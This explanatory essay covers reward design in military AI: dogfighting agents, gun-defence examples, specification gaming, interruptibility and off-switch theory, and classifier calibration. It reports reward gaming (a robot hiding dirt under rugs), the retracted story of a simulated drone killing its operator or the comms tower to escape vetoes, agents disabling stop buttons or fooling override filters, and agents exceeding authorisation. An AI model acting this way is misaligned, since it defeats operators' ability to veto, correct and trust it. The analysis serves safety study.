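One flying policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Its position reward is about +1 when it is directly behind the opponent and pointing at it, and about −1 when the two meet head-on, even if its own aim is perfect. The other two policies, the "shooters", are instead penalized for pointing away from the opponent, whichever way the opponent is facing. An attack from the front therefore scores as well as one from behind, and the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

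The shooters lose points for being in the opponent's sights, but in a head-on pass they gain about as many for having the opponent in theirs.

Pope and colleagues call one shooter aggressive and the other conservative. Both have the same inputs, network design and kinds of starting position. They differ only in how two of their rewards change with distance.

| Situation | Conservative | Aggressive |
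|---|---|---|
| Opponent in its sights | +3 at any firing range | From +2 far away to +4 close in |
| In the opponent's sights | −3 at any firing range | From −2 far away to −4 close in |

The conservative policy gains nothing by closing in, so it tends to hold a steady firing position even when its hits do little damage. The aggressive policy takes close shots, which do the most damage but can leave it open to a counter-attack. It also makes less effort to evade an opponent aiming from far away. Those four entries account for the whole difference in behavior, which a spectator might mistake for a difference in temperament.

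Heron's program also won by facing its opponents and shooting. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also had a team in the contest, notes that fighter pilots don't typically do this. Lockheed's weights suggest one reason a program might. Its selector earns up to 5 points for having the opponent in its sights and loses up to 5 for being in the opponent's. Suppose, to simplify, that a head-on pass destroys exactly one of the two aircraft. With equal weights, the pass is worth making whenever the chance of winning is above 50%. If losing its own aircraft counted ten times as much as destroying the other, the chance of winning would have to be above 10 in 11, or about 91%. A pilot, whose life is at stake, presumably wants a chance closer to 91%.

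Lockheed trained one trial version of its selector without any penalty for flying too low, although the flying policies had learned from one. It lost 3 of 300 test fights by dropping below the minimum altitude, while two similar selectors trained with the penalty lost 0 and 3 that way. So the caution that the flying policies had learned seems to have carried over, and something similar might have happened with friendly fire in the Swiss commander. But dropping too low also ended the fight, so the selector could earn no more points, whereas killing a teammate in the Swiss simulator doesn't end the fight.

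### Reward shaping

Many of these numbers exist to make learning possible. The contest scored only damage, and an untrained program rarely points its aircraft at the opponent, so it might never receive a reward to learn from. Developers therefore add smaller rewards for progress towards the goal, a technique called *reward shaping*.

Fighter pilots helped Lockheed's team design these rewards. A former pilot and an Air Force officer then watched a few recordings of the trained policies, and the team adjusted the rewards in response. Professional judgement can enter a policy this way, but the experts could only object to flying they saw in the recordings.

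Shaping can also upset the balance between rewards and penalties. The Swiss team trained an escape policy with the usual penalties for losing the aircraft, hitting a friendly and leaving the map, but no reward for kills. It then tried adding 0.1 for every time step spent more than 13 kilometres from an opponent and subtracting 0.1 for every step spent within 6 kilometres. In a training fight that could last 300 steps, 20 steps at a safe distance were now enough to offset the penalty for losing the aircraft.

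Aircraft trained with the bonus, which was meant to help them escape, survived for slightly less time than those trained with the penalties alone. When Selmonaj and colleagues made the bonus depend on high speed as well, the aircraft flew off the map more often. The researchers blame the total rewards, which could stay positive even after an aircraft was lost, so the penalties had less effect on training.

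A safer kind of reward shaping subtracts the bonus when the aircraft leaves the favoured position, with an adjustment for discounting. This can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In the Swiss test, the aircraft kept every 0.1 bonus.

### Whether the weights are values

A researcher could object that these numbers are no evidence of the Swiss team's values. Presumably nobody on the team believes that leaving a map is worse than killing two colleagues. They chose −5 to make training work.

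Training uses the value −5, but not the researchers' reason for choosing it. It pushes the policy towards whatever trades give the highest total reward, so the same weight has the same effect whether it was chosen for convenience or on principle. The Swiss friendly-fire test is direct evidence of this, because adding one penalty changed how often teammates shot each other down.

The AlphaDogfight final may be another example. To give its shooters more practice at aiming, Lockheed's team trained them in fights where both aircraft had ten times the normal health. The program also received no information about its opponent's damage and no reward for finishing off a weak opponent.

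In the final, Lockheed's program usually lost in the first head-on exchange, often to an opponent with little health left. It landed 7% more shots than Heron's program, but from farther away, so they did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it seemed to stop attacking and manoeuvre for a better position on the next pass, while Heron's program kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health in training had made future position worth more than immediate damage, and write that they "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories".

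The objection is partly right, because nobody can predict a policy's behaviour from its reward weights alone. Training only approximates good trade-offs between rewards and penalties, and only for situations that come up. Even with a tiny penalty for hitting teammates, a policy may cause few accidents when they rarely cross its line of fire, but many when the sky is crowded. Developers need to test which trade-offs a policy makes as well as calculate them.

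Reward weights do no harm while they are used only in a simulator, but Lockheed's team wrote that it was adapting its work with the goal of full-scale deployment.

### Rules for a real aircraft

AI agents first flew a full-size fighter in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The aircraft was the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

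The Washington Times (2024), citing a DARPA video, reports that the program that beat a pilot in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* adds that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so a turn that would have broken the aircraft carried no penalty for doing so. The team added these rules before the live flights.

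Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* gives a longer list of requirements that DARPA used to train and test its agents. The safety requirements were to stay within the aircraft's limits and to avoid hitting the ground or other aircraft. DARPA describes combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire" as ethical requirements. The published accounts don't give any weights for these requirements. They also don't make clear how much the agents learned from rewards and how much depended on separate software, which can block a dangerous move whatever its score.

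In September 2023 the X-62A, an F-16 under AI control, flew the first in-air dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024). The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then flew offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). That article, published by the base, reports a total of 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the 21 flights took place before the dogfights began.

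Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, reported "no violations of the training rules" by the AI, according to The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight*. He said those rules codify airmen's safety and ethical norms. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* attributes a similar claim to DARPA's video. Both claims come from organisations that ran the tests, and neither article cites an outside check.

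If the claim is accurate, it shows that machine-learning agents can follow some safety rules while flying hard manoeuvres close to another aircraft, which is a real advance on the simulator. It is weaker evidence of how reliably they do so. Even if we treat the 21 flights as equal and independent trials, seeing no violations is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 13% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. The flights weren't really equal trials, because engineers retrained the agents daily.

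How much obeying the rules hurts an AI's combat performance is also unknown. In the Swiss test, friendly fire fell but draws rose. The officials withheld the results of the X-62A dogfights for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether safer flying made the AI win less often.

The rules mostly protect the people taking part. Collision avoidance and structural limits keep the crews alive and the aircraft intact. The requirement for a clear avenue of fire comes closest to protecting bystanders, but in a practice fight over a test base, anyone in the way will probably be in another aircraft from the same exercise. An agent could follow all these rules without learning anything about people on the ground.

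The missile-evasion flights had a similar focus. Lockheed Martin announced in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (February 2026) that Test Pilot School students had flown its AI agents on the X-62A through more than 100 test points. The students chose the scenario and helped shape the training, which used billions of simulated missions. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the flights took place in late 2025 and that the aircraft responded to a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile by evading without pilot input. A safety crew stood ready to intervene and the manoeuvres stayed within structural limits, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*.

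A Lockheed executive told reporters that the aircraft had responded in a way that would save the pilot and the plane. Those are sensible priorities for a fighter under attack. But if a real missile misses over a city, the direction the aircraft turns could affect who the missile falls on. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents' training included this risk.

The latest flights relax the assumption of perfect information. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (August 2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a live T-38 jet over eight flights. The agent tracked the jet with an infrared sensor on the X-62A, whereas earlier tests had supplied simulated target data. This task is harder and more realistic, but the T-38 was flown as the target, and the stated objective did not include telling it apart from an airliner.

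## When the training objective leaves out something that matters

Training compares options only by their total reward, so an outcome that the designers left out of the reward function has no effect on which option it favours. Suppose the gun defending a town earns +1 for each drone it shoots down and loses 0.01 for each round it fires, with no penalty for harming people on the ground. It can shoot now, while the drone is over a playground, or wait a second and bring it down over the river, which takes three more rounds. Shooting now scores 0.03 more, so training favours it no matter how many children are in the playground.

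### Gaming, side effects and plain error

The wreckage on the playground is a *side effect*, a harm the gun causes while doing the job its designers wanted. The gun would have earned the same points if the playground had been empty.

In specification gaming, the unwanted behaviour itself earns the reward. If the designers reward the gun whenever a drone disappears from its radar, it may learn to turn the radar away, which earns the reward without stopping the drone. Paul Scharre, who helped develop Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, gives a real example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* (2023). A program learning to play Tetris learned to pause the game before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

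An ordinary error also lowers the system's own score. For example, the gun might mistake a gull for a drone, waste forty rounds and miss the real drone behind it. The mistakes made by the weapon that couldn't tell the two kinds of truck apart count as ordinary errors, because its reward function already subtracted 100 points for hitting a civilian truck.

More training usually reduces errors, as long as the sensors supply the necessary information. It can make gaming worse, because a better learner finds the loophole more reliably. Side effects may increase or decrease, depending on whether the harmful option saves or wastes ammunition. A rising score during training therefore suggests that errors are falling, but it is very little evidence about gaming or side effects.

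### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a loophole and measured what a simulated robot did with it. Most known cases of specification gaming were discovered by accident, after somebody noticed odd behaviour.

The robot's world is a grid of 25 squares with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can move, vacuum up one patch at a time and empty it into the bin, or cover a patch with a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that look clean, including any covered by a rug. Osei wanted the dirt in the bin, but the sensor doesn't measure that. The robot can therefore earn reward by covering dirt with rugs, or by vacuuming it up and never emptying it into the bin.

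A test of two hand-written programs confirmed the loophole. Over 20 random layouts, a program that covered the dirt averaged a sensor reading of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while one that did the task as intended averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches.

Osei then trained a Q-learning network on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes of 40 steps each. A second network lost 2 points each time it used a rug and 2 points if it ended an episode still holding dirt. It trained for 800 episodes and learned from 20 recorded demonstrations of proper cleaning, because delivering the dirt properly takes a long chain of correct moves that random trial and error rarely produces.

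| Final policy | Sensor reward only | Penalty and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Patches delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |
| Rugs used | 2 | 0 |

Anyone who watched only the sensor reading would have seen no difference between these robots.

The improvement is real, but the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused all of it, since the second robot also had more training and, apparently, was the only one with demonstrations. In an earlier version, ordinary experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the training memory, and the robot's performance fell back towards the first robot's despite the penalty. Osei also describes the final policy as free of both tricks, but the paper's totals show three patches cleared, two delivered and no rugs used. The third patch must still have been inside the robot when time ran out, though it may have been on its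 way to the bin. The first robot's figures don't quite add up either, because a reading of 23 means that three patches had disappeared from view, while the totals record two. Osei acknowledges that all of these results come from one fixed layout.

The most interesting part is a piece of bookkeeping. Every patch that stops looking dirty ends up in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

gain in sensor reading = patches delivered + penalised events

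The penalty therefore measures exactly how far the sensor's reward departs from what Osei wanted, even though the robot is never rewarded for deliveries as such. Osei calls the penalty a constraint, but in the experiment it is subtracted from the reward, so a large enough gain could outweigh it. The equation holds because Osei designed the loophole and knew every way to exploit it. Weapon designers could penalise a loophole like the rug only if they had thought of it beforehand.

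### The drone that turned on its operator

Another precaution is to let a person stop the system when its objective turns out to be wrong. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) say that every real-world application must give humans some way to intervene, though this is not enough by itself to make a system safe. A well-known story about a drone suggests how an incomplete objective could defeat this precaution too.

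In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that had to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying sites and lost points when the operator vetoed a strike, so it killed the operator. The team then deducted points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

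Nobody ran this simulation. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference and published the remarks, later reported that Hamilton had told it he "mis-spoke". According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”*, he told the society that the idea came from outside the military and that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated". Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, also told The War Zone that it was a thought experiment, not a simulation, in a statement that Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) dates to 2 June.

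Hamilton was the story's only source, and he has withdrawn it. Stefanek's denial alone would leave room for doubt, because press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida, as The War Zone initially suggested.

He still calls the outcome plausible and says the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to know that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that it could not have happened as described. Both could be right if they are talking about different kinds of system.

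### What would have to be true

For a trained drone to behave like the one in the story, several things have to hold together.

- **A veto lowers its reward.** Say each destroyed site earns 10 points and a vetoed strike earns nothing. With ten sites and three vetoes, the drone gets 70 points with the operator alive and 100 without. A penalty of 50 for killing the operator would prevent this, until somebody sends the drone on a mission with twenty sites and six vetoes, when the operator's death is worth 60. The tower has no penalty at all, so its price is zero, like the playground's.
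- **Silence counts as permission.** If the drone can't fire without a "yes", killing the operator reduces its total to nothing. The War Zone raised a version of this problem, asking whether a drone that needed human input could have rewritten its own limits.
- **It can connect the operator with the lost points.** Either its inputs show where vetoes come from, or it goes through enough trials in which the operator's death comes before a higher score.
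- **It can act against the operator.** The simulator has to contain an operator, or a tower, that a missile can hit.
- **Training tries it.** A system that learns by trial and error has to stumble on the attack before it can learn that the attack pays. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes an agent in a toy grid that learns to walk out of its way to disable a stop button. The farther away the button is, the longer the agent takes to discover this.

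The published air-combat agents are far from meeting these conditions. Neither the Swiss simulator nor the one Li and colleagues used includes an operator the agent could attack. A frozen policy also can't learn from vetoes in the field. Scharre told DefenseScoop that surprises in reinforcement learning usually come from a program following its directions literally or exploiting a flaw in the reward, and rarely from one understanding its situation and turning on its controller.

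The condition about reward would be easy to meet, though, because these agents earn points for kills and none for holding back when asked. A developer who added a simulated operator to let the agent practise being supervised might create several of the missing conditions at once.

A more general planner, one that works out sequences of actions from a model of the world, can find the attack without having tried it if its model includes the tower and the fact that orders travel through it. The operator's protection then depends on the objective and any limits on the planner's actions. In tests during 2026, some of the most capable general-purpose AI agents exceeded what their developers had authorised, but those agents had broad knowledge and open-ended software tools, whereas a typical fire-control policy can only aim and fire a gun. The comparison would be closer if an armed force put such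 an agent in charge of planning strikes.

### Learning rules that ignore a veto

Some learning rules ignore the reward lost to vetoes. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) works out which ones. It gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If we leave aside the time it takes to walk out, these interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5. The robot may then learn to stay indoors because it treats the interruptions as part of the task.

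The same thing can happen with Hamilton's drone. Suppose it must choose a route to a missile site where a strike earns 10 points. On the open route, the operator can reach it by radio and blocks 40% of strikes. The valley route carries a 2-point fuel penalty, but no veto gets through. The discount factor is 0.9.

Q-learning values each step by the best action available at the next step, whether or not the drone takes it. Sarsa, another common rule, uses the action the drone actually takes, including any the operator forces on it.

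| Learning rule | Open route | Valley route | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 − 2 = 7 | Stay in radio contact |
| Sarsa | 0.9 × (0.6 × 10) = 5.4 | 9 − 2 = 7 | Avoid the operator |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that, in the long run, interruptions don't change what Q-learning learns. Sarsa lacks this property unless its updates use the action its policy would have chosen without the interruption. The proofs assume that the system keeps exploring a finite world forever. Interruptions also can't be certain from the start, or the system would never learn what happens without them.

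The training software has to record a veto as the drone holding fire. If it records the veto as a shot that earned nothing, the value Q-learning assigns to firing on the open route falls to 6, and the valley looks better again.

Orseau and Armstrong left open what happens with methods that search directly for a good policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that searching for the policy with the highest total reward creates an incentive to get around overrides. Such a policy might steer towards places with less supervision, like the valley, or pick actions that don't trigger the override. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the learned filter guarding it. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because a system that can't learn from a change to its actions won't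 learn to avoid damaging itself.

A bigger drawback for a weapon is that it doesn't learn from being stopped. An operator could block a Q-learning drone from firing at ambulances a thousand times, and it would value firing at them as highly as before. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already written a correct reward function, so the agent doesn't need to learn from vetoes. If the designers forgot ambulances, operators could still block each shot, but the drone wouldn't learn that firing at ambulances is bad.

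### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) treats a human's veto as information about whether an action is good. Its robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. A rational human allows the action only if it is good for her, so the robot loses nothing by waiting, and gains something whenever the action could be either good or bad.

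Suppose a gun could shoot down an unarmed spy drone over a street. With probability 0.6, the street is empty and the shot is worth +10. With probability 0.4, people are below and the shot is worth −20. Holding fire is worth 0.

- Fire without asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Hold fire: 0
- Ask a well-informed operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is worth 6 more than holding fire, the next best choice, so the gun should ask as long as the penalty for waiting is less than 6. If the penalty is larger, the gun should hold fire, because firing without asking is still worth −2.

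That changes if the drone carries a bomb and letting it through is worth −15. Firing blindly, at −2, is then better than holding fire. A well-informed operator would still hold fire when people are below, because −15 is less bad than −20, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−15) = 0, only 2 more than firing blindly. In this example, the more dangerous the target, the shorter the delay needed to make asking the worse choice, and incoming missiles are among the most dangerous targets.

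*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) attaches a penalty to both asking and overseeing. In one two-signal case, an AI that asks about every proposal does worse than one that asks only when its own evidence is worrying, because it incurs more penalties for asking and the human can no longer take a question as a hint that something may be wrong.

### When the operator makes mistakes

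With the unarmed drone, suppose the operator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever answer is right. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6, down from 6. Asking is worth nothing at an error rate of about 43%. If the operator approves everything, asking is worth −2, the same as firing without asking.

A veto is informative even if the operator is sometimes wrong. A veto from the operator who errs 10% of the time raises the chance that there are people in the street from 40% to about 86%. Unlike the Q-learning drone, a gun built to use this information could become more careful over streets like that one.

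Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is better able than the toddler to decide what to do. In their model, a robot that is certain of its objective should defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that, with an imperfect human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

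But a weapon might treat a competent operator like the toddler. Suppose the gun estimates a 95% chance that the street is empty. Firing without asking then seems to be worth 8.5, and asking an operator who errs 10% of the time seems to be worth 8.45, so the gun fires without asking. If the true chance is still 60%, firing is worth −2, while asking would have been worth 4.6. *The Veto Variable (2026)* cites a similar objection by the researcher Ryan Carey, that a robot with the wrong starting beliefs about human values or human rationality can resist correction even inside a framework meant to prevent it.

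Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective, so making the gun uncertain about everything isn't a solution. They also point out that the human in their model is the robot's only source of information. If the gun could get the same facts from a street camera, it might do better to disable its off switch, check the camera and then decide.

None of the air-combat agents described so far works like the robot in this game. Their reward functions are fixed, so a veto never counts as evidence that the weights are wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) produces a similar tendency to ask from learned rewards, without requiring the AI to be uncertain about what the human wants. This is closer to how developers train such agents now. But someone has to set the reward for asking, and that reward can be wrong in the same ways as any other.

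## What a weapon can perceive and foresee in the time it has

Even with a complete reward function, a weapon has to recognise what is in front of its sensors and choose an action based on what each option would lead to. In a time-critical engagement, it may have only milliseconds to do both.

### Acting from training and planning ahead

A trained policy is fast because it only runs a fixed calculation. The calculation takes the same time in easy and hard situations, and it includes no prediction of what would happen next. The policy relies on the results of its training, much as a driver brakes at a familiar bend without thinking about skidding.

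The alternative is to plan at the moment of decision. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, compared the two approaches on 103 simulated control tasks. Their planner tries out 512 possible sequences of actions, using a learned model of the world to predict where each one leads and how much reward it brings. It generates new sequences close to the best ones, repeats the process, carries out only the first action and then starts again. The fast policy is a small network that the researchers trained to copy the planner's choices. These are the averages for one of their four groups of tasks, in which simulated bodies move about and handle objects:

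| | Fast policy | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 1.6 ms | 27.3 ms |
| Score | 623 | 820 |
| Score with noise, pushes and altered gravity | 405 | 616 |

The disturbances lowered the fast policy's score by 35% and the planner's by 25%. The gap varied a lot across groups. In one, the fast policy did about as well as the planner (87% success against 84%), and in another it did far worse (19% against 65%).

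Whether 27 milliseconds is too long depends on the job. A dogfighting program that adjusts its controls 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each decision, so this planner would be too slow. A gun with two seconds for each drone could run the planner more than 70 times. Lack of time is therefore a good reason not to plan every movement of an aircraft, but a weaker reason not to plan a shot. However, Goh and colleagues timed these tasks on a data-centre processor, and a small weapon would probably carry a slower one.

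Planning also gets harder as the number of targets grows. A gun facing 25 drones could shoot at them in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ different orders. *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (2026) found that the time for an exact search grew exponentially with the number of targets, while a trained policy took the same time however many there were. Training the policy took far longer than any of the searches, but it happens before the mission.

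More planning time doesn't make Goh and colleagues' planner account for harms that the designers left out of the reward function. This is because it scores each sequence of actions with a learned estimate of reward, and uses a learned action value for everything after the last planned step.

A system can also use both. Goh and colleagues added a gate that measures how far the current situation is from familiar ones and hands the decision to the planner when the distance is too large. At one setting, the combination took 6.5 milliseconds per decision on average and kept 96% of the planner's score. Disturbances raised the share of decisions sent to the planner from 18% to 45%. The gate reacts only once the system is in an unfamiliar situation, which may be too late for a weapon.

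In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) instead trained a second policy to choose between reacting and planning. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds more for each step planned. If planning adds half a unit per step, planning and carrying out a four-step route takes 6 units. Reacting takes 4 if the fast policy follows the same route, but perhaps 10 if it goes off course. The second policy learns to tell these cases apart partly from how much the outputs of several copies of the fast policy differ. On navigation tasks, agents using it reached the goal sooner than agents that always reacted or always planned. In combat, the target also keeps moving during a delay, so a plan may be out of date before the weapon acts on it.

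### How far ahead the AlphaDogfight program looked

The settings that Pope and colleagues published for Lockheed's AlphaDogfight program are enough to work out how far ahead its training looked. The flying policies made 50 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward n steps away counted for 0.99ⁿ of its full value. Adding up these weights over an endless future gives

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

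Engineers usually call this the effective horizon, and here it is 100 steps, or 2 seconds. The selector above the flying policies used the same discount factor but made only 10 decisions a second, so its 100-step horizon lasted 10 seconds.

| Delay before the outcome | Weight for the flying policies | Weight for the selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 61% | 90% |
| 2 seconds | 37% | 82% |
| 10 seconds | 0.7% | 37% |
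| 30 seconds | Practically 0 | 5% |
| 60 seconds | Practically 0 | 0.2% |

Harms beyond the horizon still count, but very little. If a manoeuvre is certain to cause a harm of −100 ten seconds later, that harm is weighted as only −0.66 for the flying policies. By comparison, the conservative policy receives about +3 for having the opponent in its sights for a fiftieth of a second.

Developers can lengthen the horizon by raising the discount factor. At 50 decisions a second, a factor of 0.998 would extend it from two seconds to ten. Learning then tends to become slower and less stable, because each estimate depends on many more later events.

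One reply is that a policy doesn't need to look far ahead if its reward function scores early signs of what is coming. Fighter pilots helped Lockheed's team design a reward for being in the "control zone", a region behind the opponent where the opponent can't take away the attacker's advantage. The zone is roughly 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000. A policy that earns points for being there doesn't have to predict a kill half a minute later. The penalty for flying too low is at half strength at 1,300 feet, although the aircraft loses only below 1,000. In both cases, people used their knowledge of what tends to happen later to design a reward or penalty that the policy receives immediately.

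This is a good reply for dogfighting, where pilots have spent a century learning which positions lead to trouble. But it works only if somebody has foreseen the consequence and the sensors can detect an early sign of it. Wreckage that falls 3,000 metres at 50 metres a second lands after a minute, when even the selector gives it almost no weight. The contest's simulation stopped before any wreckage could land, because the fight ended as soon as either aircraft ran out of health, so no discount factor could have taken the landing into account.

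Other harms take much longer to appear. If a stray round cuts a hospital's power line, patients may die hours later. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon on a border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. A crisis that starts this way could last for weeks. To give such harms any weight, designers have to penalize something immediate, such as firing when the wind is blowing towards a town.

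### How many flagged tracks are hostile

The AlphaDogfight program received exact positions, with no sensor noise. A real air-defence weapon has to start from *tracks*, each a series of radar or camera detections that a computer has attributed to one moving object.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 tracks over a region are hostile. A classifier catches 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10 hostile tracks (99% of 10) and about 10 harmless ones (1% of 990). A weapon that fired at every flagged track would be wrong half the time, even though its classifier classifies 99% of all tracks correctly.

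The cause is the *base rate*, the share of tracks that are actually hostile. The same classifier gives very different results when that share changes.

| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |

*Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from astronomy. In it, ten out of a million radio signals are artificial. A detector finds all ten but also flags about 1,000 natural signals, so only about 1% of the signals it flags are artificial.

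The same classifier could be good enough for a ship under attack from a large salvo and unacceptable over a busy airport. If only 10 tracks in 1,000 are hostile, the classifier can flag no more than 1 harmless track in 10,000, instead of 1 in 100, for 99% of its flags to be right, and it must still catch nearly all the hostile ones.

### Calibration

Most classifiers give a score rather than a yes or no. The scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the tracks given each score are hostile, so that nine in ten of the tracks scored 0.9 are hostile. Calibrated scores can still be useless. In the first example above, a classifier that gave every track 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would never pick out a hostile one.

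Calibration matters because a weapon may fire whenever the score passes a threshold. With the truck rewards used earlier, firing has a positive expected reward when the chance that a truck carries ammunition is above about 91%. A score of 0.95 implies an expected reward of 4.5 points, but if only 80% of the trucks with that score carry ammunition, the expected reward is −12 points.

A change in the base rate alone can spoil calibration. If half the tracks in training were hostile, a track flagged by the 99% classifier had a 99% chance of being hostile. Over the region with 10 hostile tracks in 1,000, a flagged track has only a 50% chance of being hostile. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in a war they may have to guess it.

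Distribution shift is harder to handle because it also changes the classifier's error rates. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier tests in which several popular ways of estimating uncertainty became much less reliable after a shift. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) found that existing methods of adjusting the scores for a new setting overestimate the classifier's accuracy because they rely on data from the old one. It proposes estimating accuracy from unlabeled data collected in the new setting, but collecting that data takes time, which is a problem if the weapon has to work there on the first day.

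### Radar images from an unfamiliar angle

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) measured how well target recognition works on data that differ from the training data. The researchers, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, trained 50 networks to sort radar images of vehicles into ten types. They trained on simulated images because real ones are expensive.

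They also added heavy random noise to the training images. Networks trained without the noise scored between 11% and 26% on a set of real images, while those trained with it scored between 73% and 92%. The noise presumably stopped the networks from relying on small details and on backgrounds that were cleaner than real ones. The higher scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same real images to choose the amount of noise.

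On average, the 50 networks scored 94% on simulated images without noise, 79% on real images from similar angles and 54% on real images from a much steeper angle. The steep set had only 114 images and two types of vehicle, but scores on it ranged from 11% to 96%, although the networks had the same design and training images and differed only in the random numbers they started from. Developers who retrain a classifier therefore need to test it again under unfamiliar conditions, even if they have not deliberately changed anything.

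A weapon might avoid some of these errors if it could detect that an image was unfamiliar and hold fire. Rainey and colleagues tested one such detector. It measures how far a new image lies from the nearest training image inside the network, and flags the image if the distance is larger than for 99% of the training images. These are the results for two of the networks:

| Test images | Network | Classified correctly | Flagged as unfamiliar |
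|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no noise | A | 98% | 66% |
| Simulated, no noise | D | 93% | 91% |
| Real, similar angle | A | 69% | 30% |
| Real, similar angle | D | 87% | 32% |
| Real, steep angle | A | 26% | 88% |
| Real, steep angle | D | 81% | 96% |

The detector flagged most of the simulated images, even though the networks classified them very well. It flagged far fewer of the real images from similar angles, which the networks classified less accurately. Network A misclassified about 220 of those real images that the detector had not flagged. On the steep images, the detector flagged more images for network D than for network A, yet network D classified many more correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of flag is not a good stand-in for accuracy.

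The flag was still somewhat useful. Among the real images from similar angles, network A classified 76% of the unflagged ones and 52% of the flagged ones correctly, and the other three networks that the researchers examined closely showed smaller gaps in the same direction. So a flag is a good reason to look again, but the lack of one is a poor reason to fire. The gate that Goh and colleagues built also measures distance from familiar data inside a network. It coped with simulated pushes and noise, but the image results give reason to doubt that a similar gate would reliably catch a weapon misidentifying vehicles.

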